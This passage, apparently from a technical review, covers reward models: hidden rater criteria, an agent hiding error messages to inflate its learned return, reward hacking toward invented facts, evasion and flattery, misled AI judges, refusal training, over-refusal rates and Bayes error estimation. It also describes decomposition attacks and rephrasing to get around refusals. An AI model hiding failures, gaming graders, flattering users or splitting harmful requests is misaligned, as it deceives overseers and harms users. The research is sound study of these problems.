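Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide range of scores suggests that the value of a response depends on information missing from the reward model's input. For a whole dataset, r² is the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for.

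The researchers tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained the reward model on both halves together, without indicating which criterion the raters had used. They then had it score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one. They also measured how often the model's scores matched raters' choices of the more helpful response to ordinary requests.

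| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious ranking | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, fixed scores | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious ranking | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

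In the version with a mean and a deviation, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the combined data. DPL thus detected the missing instructions without any record of them. Detection alone did not make the scores safer. When the researchers used average scores, both DPL models ranked harmful responses first more often than the standard model did. Ranking each response by the lowest 1% of its range improved the results because it penalises responses that raters disagree about.

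That penalty suits jailbreaks because the disagreement comes from the harm. In the Pell Grant example, it comes from a minority's need, so a cautious ranking could place the useful response even lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend that developers read the responses with wide score ranges, which would let them tell the two cases apart.

### When the rater cannot see what happened

A person who rates an AI agent's work may see only part of it. If the agent installs software, for example, the rater may see a log but not the state of the computer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who forms beliefs about what happened from the observations, and then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula according to the expected return. The return is the total reward over the whole task. A standard reward model trained on these choices learns, up to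 a constant,

learned return = the rater's expected return, given the observations

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and a rater who sees no error message believes with probability 0.7 that the installation succeeded. When no message is visible, the learned return is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1), or 0.4, whether the installation worked or not. A failure with a visible error message scores −1, so hiding the message raises the agent's learned return by 1.4. In Lang and colleagues' version, the agent hides the message by extending the command with a short instruction that discards all error messages.

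A silent success also scores 0.4, which is less than its true value. If the agent could prove its success with a long log that reduced the true return by 0.3 because it wasted the reader's time, the learned return would be 0.7. Training would favour the long log, although a silent success is worth more.

Lang and colleagues define both problems by comparing an agent's policy (its way of behaving) with a reference policy. The overestimation error is how far the learned return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its learned return are both higher than the reference policy's. Hiding the error message is an example. A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's, as with the long log.

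Their theorem concerns a policy that is optimal by the learned return but not by the true return. Compared with any policy that is optimal by the true return but not by the learned one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who follow the model above. The same events must always produce the same observations, and the rater's beliefs after an observation must not depend on the agent's policy. The proof rests on an identity about averages:

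learned return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy that training favours has a higher learned return but a lower true return than the reference, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. This argument gives the direction of the errors but not their size, which could be trivial. It also requires no claim about what the agent believes or intends, so it avoids the labelling problem that hampers research on lies by AI models. However, "deceptive" here also covers behaviour that the agent may have found by trial and error.

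The assumption that the rater's beliefs stay fixed matters because training changes how often silent logs come from failures. A rater's estimate of 0.7 may be accurate at first but far too high once the agent has learned to hide errors. Lang and colleagues show that the learned and true returns of a policy would agree on average if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, a case they call unrealistic.

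### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

If a developer knows what raters believe after each observation, the reward model can account for those beliefs, which sometimes recovers the true return. In the installation example, the developer knows that 0.7 × (value of success) + 0.3 × (value of failure) = 0.4, taking the value of doing nothing as zero. A success value of 1 and a failure value of −1 fit this equation, but so do 0.1 and 1.1, which would make failure better than success. If other comparisons show that a visible success is worth 1, and if an unseen success is worth the same, failure must be worth −1.

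Lang and colleagues give the general condition as ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, where B is the table of the rater's beliefs and Γ converts rewards for individual states into returns for whole sequences. An alternative return function is indistinguishable from the true one if the difference between them averages to zero under the rater's beliefs after every observation. Under the condition, the only such difference that an assignment of rewards to states can produce is zero. The choices then determine the true return up to a constant, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

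Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a method that uses the rater's beliefs, testing both with a simulated rater in four versions of the software task. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The other method found it three times, though the researchers attribute one success to luck because the rater's choices had not determined the return. Real raters' beliefs are unknown, and nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that affect the reward.

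### Cues that stand in for quality

A rater who sees an entire response may still lack the time or knowledge to check it. Length, layout and tone are easy to judge, and a reward model can learn them as proxies for quality. Researchers measure this by changing one such cue while keeping the rest of the response as similar as possible.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each of these cues, three people chose between the responses in each of 100 pairs. The choices of four reward models differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. A cue's presence had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

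The preference data contained weaker versions of some of these patterns. When only one of two responses had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' preference for lists mostly matched people's, so it was not much of an error. To weaken the effect of the other cues, the researchers added training pairs in which the worse response also contained the cue. Disagreement fell to 32.5% overall but rose slightly for lists and flattery.

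Reward models can also favor answers that sound confident. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. When they put "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the confident version higher than the hedged one. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn to sound certain whether or not it knew the answer.

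Efforts to remove a bias can also reverse it. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between wrong and correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct solutions were about 170 words long, or almost 480 when padded. An older model was close to guessing when the correct solutions were unpadded, but usually chose them when they were padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training towards others. It also argues that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because longer responses often contain more information.

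Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' biases toward long and confident answers. For each bias, they found a direction in the model's internal activity, such as the one separating hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. Afterward, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they judged correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The models already contained some information about their own reliability, but their general preference for confidence had hidden it. The same method did not work well for the bias toward agreeing with the user, which does not seem to correspond to a single direction.

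### Invention and evasion

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) examined what chatbots learn from reward models that cannot check facts. They trained two reward models, one from a small Qwen model and one from a small Llama model, on comparisons from the same pool. They gave the Qwen version fewer comparisons so that the two would be equally accurate. Neither could recognise correct answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, responses that accepted it scored about as well as responses that did not.

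The researchers then trained chatbots against each reward model and asked the chatbots 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Chatbot | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
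| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and chatbots trained with it invented such details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look up an answer, so chatbots trained with it avoided answering. Neither reward model was as selective as the conservative ones described earlier. The difference between the two also shows that preference data do not fully determine which proxy a reward model learns. The starting model probably made a difference, although the unequal amounts of training data could have contributed.

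Wang and colleagues measured quality with two larger reward models, whose scores they checked against separate AI judges. By this measure, 41–66% of the chatbots' gains in reward did not correspond to better responses. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when both the chatbot and the reward model came from Qwen, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Length was associated with 14–30% of that gain across the four pairings. The models in these pairings had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the larger reward models may also miss some aspects of quality.

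### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, did not increase in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because neither reward model scored it much higher than disagreement. Whether human preference data encourage sycophancy depends on the dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how far responses agreed with users' claims in three datasets. The table shows the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

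| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since a good response should agree with a user who is right. But a reward model that cannot determine whether a claim is valid may learn that agreement is good in general, much as the classifier in the forum example learned that lowercase letters indicated harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest balancing the data by the validity of the user's claim.

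AI judges, which are language models used to grade responses, can favour agreement more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three of them, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version of a response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Giving a judge something to check against

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a weak AI judge accepted a short, tidy but wrong solution to a word problem about a city's population. The small model that wrote it miscalculated 3 × 2000 − 500 as 550, skipped a doubling and answered 1,550 instead of 12,000. Explanations can also mislead judges that look at pictures. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that adding an ordinary plausible explanation to an answer shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did, even though the picture, question and answer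 stayed the same.

A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, derive how well such a judge can separate right answers from wrong ones. If it solves a fraction c of the questions, each with k possible answers, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong ones, then

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

On four-option questions, a judge that solves 70% has an AUC of 0.80, and one that solves 25% is guessing. The formula assumes the judge and the model it grades make independent mistakes. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as Kim and colleagues found for pairs of language models, the AUC falls to 0.76. Verification can be easier than these figures suggest when a quick check is available, such as whether the units are right, or when a rubric or outside evidence supplies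 the standard.

A judge given a reference answer can compare answers instead of solving the question itself. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this with 755 questions about solar cells, using correct answers they had calculated from a database of experiments. Three AI judges graded 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the agreement between each judge's verdicts and the grades based on the calculated answers.

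| Judge | With the reference answer | With retrieved material | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

Even the smallest judge did better with the reference than Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, did without it. Retrieved passages barely helped Opus because many questions concerned medians or trends across hundreds of papers, and it had at most eight passages to judge from. With those passages, Opus estimated that 20.8% of answers were correct, which was almost exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones. Without a reference or retrieved passages, both smaller judges ranked the system that looked nothing up first among six, although it was right only 4.2% of the time.

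Opus accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw more relevant evidence. For one system that answered by querying the database, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer. This fell to 26.0% when Opus could see the queries and their results, partly because it could spot errors such as calculating a mean instead of a median. It fell to 0.8% when Opus could see the reference answer.

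Judges can also look for evidence themselves. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges that could search the web and run code. In one test, the judges compared pairs of long factual responses, one of which contained planted errors. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o identified the better response 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt, which told it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time without search and 80% with it. Excluding ties, human annotators were right about 77% of the time. Across all the tests, which included mathematics and programming, the tools helped in many cases but not all.

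Instructions can introduce biases as well as reduce them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading rubrics around values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and with matching rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, training with the emphasising rubrics produced undue agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

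## Harmful intent in requests to chatbots

Developers also use reward models in refusal training, which rewards a chatbot for complying with harmless requests and declining harmful ones. When the requested information could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, the chatbot has to infer the sender's intent from the request. It therefore learns to classify intent, although it outputs an answer or a refusal instead of a label.

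As with the question about the lock, the request often leaves the intent open. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher, a student revising for an exam and someone planning an attack could all send that question. Researchers call such requests dual-use. Knowing more biology does not always help to identify the intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

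Senders can also choose their words, unlike patients, who have no say in how their X-rays look. If a model learns that certain phrases are associated with harmful intent, attackers can avoid those phrases, while honest people who don't know this keep using them.

### Two wordings of the same request

The wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's refusal-trained model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which began "Tell me how to". In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first as a design calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive or incendiary device.

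Yuan and colleagues call the second wording slightly more explicitly malicious, but a fireworks technician could have written either. The two responses also make little sense together. If the details are too dangerous to give to strangers, o3 should have withheld them both times. Otherwise there was no reason to refuse, and anyone refused could get the answer by rephrasing.

### Scoring the reply instead of the request

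Yuan and colleagues propose safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to consult a written safety policy and pick one of three kinds of response. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each reply, reward models give a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

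r = h × s

A reply can have a high h because it does what the user asked or because it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. The table gives invented scores for four replies to a dual-use request.

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
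| The same overview with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can make up for a mild violation but not a severe one. If the safety model gave the last reply 0.8 instead of 0.7, the reward would be 0.64 and training would favour including the risky detail. Adding detail increases the reward whenever it raises h by a larger factor than it lowers s, so what training favours depends heavily on how strictly the safety model scores borderline replies.

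OpenAI used to judge requests about illicit behaviour by whether they sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under its rewritten policy, the test is whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not give detailed help. Intent still counts when the user states it. If someone writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

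This changes the target to one that is easier to judge from the text, because a grader can see how much operational detail a reply contains but not what the sender plans to do. When GPT-5 received the first fireworks request, it withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

### Results by apparent intent

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. They compared two pairs of models, and each model answered every prompt four times. The models in the first pair had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data, but one was trained on refusals and the other on safe completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that also differ in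 many other ways. An AI grader marked each reply safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table compares the safe-completion model in each pair with the refusal-trained one.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Safety, released pair | Helpfulness of safe replies, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | Slightly higher |
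| Malicious | About the same | 10 percentage points higher | Over 1 point higher on the 4-point scale |

The controlled pair gives better evidence about the training method, and it supports the claim that safe completions make replies to dual-use prompts safer. The gain on malicious prompts appeared only in the released pair, so it may come from other differences between o3 and GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models learn the method better. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

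The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. An outright refusal scores 1, advice about safety scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by replacing "I can't help with that" with an explanation and some suggestions, without revealing anything it previously withheld.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions. Three to five people compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found its replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Of the released models, GPT-5 also had milder failures than o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies moderately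 or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A language model sorted the prompts in the table into the three intent classes from their text alone. Yuan and colleagues say that it "tends to lean conservative", calling some prompts malicious that were arguably dual-use. They themselves put the two fireworks requests in different classes. "Malicious" here means that a prompt sounded malicious to a third party, since nobody asked the senders what they wanted. The comparison between models is still fair because both answered the same prompts, but the results cannot show how many attackers or honest users got less help. The dual-use label is more reliable because it means only that the intent is unclear, which can be judged from the prompt.

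Later research has tried to produce safe completions without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, using two directions in that activity. One separates harmful prompts the model refuses from harmful prompts it answers, and the other separates refusals that include a reason and an alternative from bare refusals. When a prompt makes the model likely to refuse, the method pushes the activity along the first direction at the start of the reply, then shifts towards the second. On small Llama and Qwen models, this produced more constructive replies to harmful prompts and preserved performance on harmless ones.

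Kwon and colleagues also found that earlier steering methods often produced stock refusals. One intervened on many ordinary mathematics problems, and another missed many harmful prompts. Their own trigger was more consistent, but it relies on the model's existing tendency to refuse. If that tendency depends on wording, as it did in o3, the trigger will too.

### The same reply for different readers

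Judging the reply only partly removes the hidden variable, because the harm a reply does depends on who reads it. Instructions that help a licensed technician work safely could help someone else hurt people. Scoring a reply for safety therefore requires assuming some mix of readers.

Suppose ten of every thousand people who send a certain request are attackers. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each of the other 990, and an overview is worth 0.4 to each of them but is useless to attackers. Giving everyone the full answer instead of the overview adds 990 × 0.6, or 594 units of benefit. It is the better policy only if the average attacker does less than 59.4 units of harm with it. That may be true of a request about opening locks, but it is unlikely for one about dangerous pathogens.

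Readers may also combine a reply with other information. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a request that any chatbot would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking questions. Each answer might deserve a perfect safety score by itself, because the harm comes from one person having all of them.

### Adding information about the sender

Wybitul proposes giving the system more information. Asking users to explain themselves in the chat is not enough, because an attacker can invent a job and a purpose. Models can accept such stories too readily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

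In Wybitul's scheme, a developer sorts possible outputs by risk and decides which credentials a user needs for each category. Basic biology might be open to everyone, while gene-editing protocols require an identity check and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. In the example above, if a check reduced attackers from ten in a thousand to one in ten thousand, giving the full answer would be the better policy up to about 6,000 units of harm per attacker, compared with 59 without the check.

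The inconvenience might be small. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, an existing set of filters wrongly refused around 0.5%. If a developer demands credentials only for requests it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some gain access. But nobody had tested the scheme when Wybitul published the proposal. It would link people's identities to their questions, and researchers in some countries may be unable to get the required certificate.

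A credential is also a proxy for intent, since it records someone's training or employer, not what they plan to do with an answer. A certified biologist can intend harm, while a curious amateur who means no harm has no certificate to show. Credentials are, however, much harder to fake than wording.

Anthropic now sells access on a similar principle. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company first restricted a powerful new model to a handful of organisations, then released a safeguarded version to the public in June, less than three months later. The two current versions, released in November, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in those fields can apply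 for Mythos through verification programmes.

Requests flagged by Fable's safeguards usually go to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This affects measured performance more on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. On a coding test described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the previous version of Fable scored 55.8% and the previous version of Mythos scored 60.9%.

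Vetting an organisation leaves much unknown about a particular request from one of its employees, so Anthropic keeps other protections in place. The life sciences programme relaxes only the safeguards that hinder professional research, and by default Anthropic keeps data from Mythos and Fable for 30 days for safety monitoring. Monitoring over time could reveal a decomposition attack that isn't apparent from any single request.

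### Counting needless refusals

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI soon saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

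An August update to Anthropic's classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In September, Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the earlier safeguards. Some of that reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities rather than from a better ability to recognise harmless requests.

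These figures count interventions but don't show how many were needless, because an intervention is needless only if the sender meant no harm. Developers can avoid this problem by testing models on prompts they have already classed as benign. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a refusal rate of 0.04% on benign prompts about child safety, down from 0.67% for Opus 4.6. On benign prompts about disordered eating, the rate was 0.01%.

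Such low rates can coexist with Fable's frequent interventions because the two come from different parts of the system. According to the system card for the 5.1 models, the model itself rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, while separate classifiers continued to block some benign uses as a precaution. The rates also depend on the subject and on how cautious the developer wants to be. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

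A better classifier can reduce mistakes on requests whose content shows they are harmless, such as a question about a blood test result. It can help less with requests from security professionals who test a client's defences by attacking them. Fable 5.1 sends those requests to a weaker model even when they are legitimate, because a criminal could word them identically.

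## Estimating how well a label can be predicted

Before paying to train an intent classifier, a developer would want to know whether a request can reveal its sender's intent. Several methods estimate in advance how accurately any model, or a particular kind of model, could predict a label from its input.

### Averaging the uncertainty in soft labels

The simplest method needs neither a model nor the inputs. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, start from soft labels, which give a probability for each class in place of a single answer. If a request is harmful with probability c, the best guess is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The average over n requests estimates the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor could reach:

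estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

If four inputs have soft labels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the smaller of each input's two class probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average, 0.3, is the estimated Bayes error, so no model could expect to exceed 70% accuracy on inputs like these. With exact probabilities for 1,000 inputs, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within about 2 percentage points of the true Bayes error. A hospital could make this estimate from doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without storing any patient records.

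Developers rarely have exact probabilities, so they usually ask several people to label each input and use the share who chose each class. With few annotators, this makes labels look more predictable than they are. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 for every input and three annotators label each one. All three agree a quarter of the time, and the formula gives an error of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, and it gives an error of one third. The estimated error averages 0.25, half the true value. With a single annotator, it is always zero.

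Ishida and colleagues can remove this bias if they know which class is more likely for each input, by counting how often the labels disagree with that class. This works even with one label per input, but it requires already knowing what the best possible classifier would predict for every input.

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proved that the bias also shrinks quickly as the number of annotators grows, unless many inputs have probabilities near 0.5. For CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into animals and objects, with about 50 annotators per picture, the new result limits the bias to 0.00276. The earlier theory allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is larger than any possible Bayes error for two classes.

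Emotion datasets usually have far fewer annotators. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined GoEmotions, a set of online comments with about 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions merged into seven classes, a standard classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the correction for the small number of annotators, so a better classifier could reduce the error by as much as 13 percentage points or not at all.

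Some of the disagreement also came from careless annotation rather than ambiguous comments. Depending on how both problems were handled, the estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. After further checks, Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable for these annotators and for models that see only the text.

### Soft labels for blurred pictures

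Adding annotators does not improve the estimate if they are judging something different from what the recorded label describes. The photographs in CIFAR-10 came from web searches for words such as "cat". They were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people then removed the wrong ones. The recorded labels therefore largely reflect the full-size pictures. Other people later provided soft labels after seeing only the shrunken versions, and they were less certain. The Bayes error estimated from these soft labels was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing network.

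Ishida and colleagues suggest that a test error below the estimated Bayes error may mean that developers have overfitted a model to the test set. In this case, Ushio and colleagues attribute the low error to a mismatch between the two sets of labels. The network recognised small pictures that confused people, so people's doubts made the recorded labels seem more uncertain than they were.

Ushio and colleagues correct such soft labels by comparing them with the recorded ones. Their preferred method, isotonic calibration, sorts the inputs by soft label and finds the probabilities that best fit the recorded labels without decreasing along that order. Suppose people give four pictures soft labels of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for "animal", and the recorded labels are "object" for the first two and "animal" for the others. The uncorrected estimate of the Bayes error is 0.35. Calibration changes the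 soft labels to 0, 0, 1 and 1, which lowers the estimate to zero. Soft labels could separate four pictures this cleanly by luck, so a real estimate needs far more data. With enough data, the method finds the true Bayes error as long as the soft labels rank the inputs correctly, even if the original probabilities are wrong.

Calibrated probabilities can still give a bad estimate. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the label occurs, so that 30% of the inputs given 0.3 have the label, for example. If half of a set of clear pictures show animals, giving every picture 0.5 is calibrated, but the formula then returns a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

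Soft labels are also hard to get from the people whose state the label describes. A hundred annotators can label the same tweet, but its author can give only one answer about whether it was sarcastic. A developer could calibrate the annotators' soft labels against authors' answers, but this would work only if the soft labels correctly ranked the tweets by how likely they were to be meant sarcastically.

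### Nearest neighbours

If each input has only one label, a developer can compare that label with the labels of similar inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, that example is almost identical to the new input, so the classifier is wrong whenever the two have different labels. For the lock question with 5% burglars, its error rate is 9.5%, the same as that of a network that draws its answers at random in proportion to the labels.

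In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that the nearest-neighbour error with unlimited data, R, sets limits on the Bayes error (BER):

R / (1 + √(1 − CR/(C − 1))) ≤ BER ≤ R

C is the number of classes. For the lock question, R is 0.095 and the lower limit is 0.05, which equals the true Bayes error because every sender has the same chance of meaning harm. The limits can be far apart. If half of the inputs determined the label and the other half made both labels equally likely, the lower limit would be about 0.15 and the true Bayes error 0.25.

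With limited data, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared several estimators on simulated data with a known Bayes error. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. But to keep 95% of estimates within a range of 5 percentage points, they needed at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 when each input had just four features. Images have far more features than that, and even a small one from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers.

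### A feasibility check with pretrained features

Renggli and colleagues make nearest neighbours practical for pictures and text by comparing features from pretrained networks, which tend to place similar inputs close together. The user gives their system, Snoopy, a dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy converts the examples into features using more than 15 networks and simpler methods, finds the nearest-neighbour error for each set of features, and applies the lower limit above. If the lowest result is no higher than the error the target allows, Snoopy reports that the target is realistic.

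Taking the lowest estimate makes sense because most of the estimates are likely to be too high. Converting an input can discard information about the label but cannot add any, and having too few examples usually raises the error further. A report of "unrealistic" can therefore be wrong if the dataset is too small or no network extracts the relevant features, while a report of "realistic" can be wrong because the true Bayes error may be well above the lower limit.

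Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on six image and text datasets, with up to 40% of the labels replaced at random, and on versions of two of them with real annotation mistakes. Its estimates were mostly at least as good as those from training simple classifiers or running an automated model search. On two collections of film reviews, a simple classifier did slightly better.

The check took about 16 minutes for CIFAR-100 on one graphics processor, compared with almost ten hours to fine-tune a larger network once. For half a million Yelp reviews it took almost eight and a half hours, mostly because the language models that supplied the features were slow. If the user corrects some labels, Snoopy can update the result in under a millisecond, because the nearest neighbours stay the same.

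Snoopy also estimates how many more examples the user would need to reach a target. For one target on a noisy version of CIFAR-100, it estimated fewer than 10,000. For harder targets, the estimates rose to more than 16 million, which Renggli and colleagues consider untrustworthy. Their formula assumes that the error keeps falling towards zero as the dataset grows, which can't happen if the labels contain random mistakes. They tested Snoopy only on wrong labels and left incomplete inputs, such as the lock question, for later work.

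### Usable information

The Bayes error is the error of a predictor with unlimited ability, so it is zero for the burglary plan in Hungarian even if the developer's model knows no Hungarian. Shannon information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, has the same limitation. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

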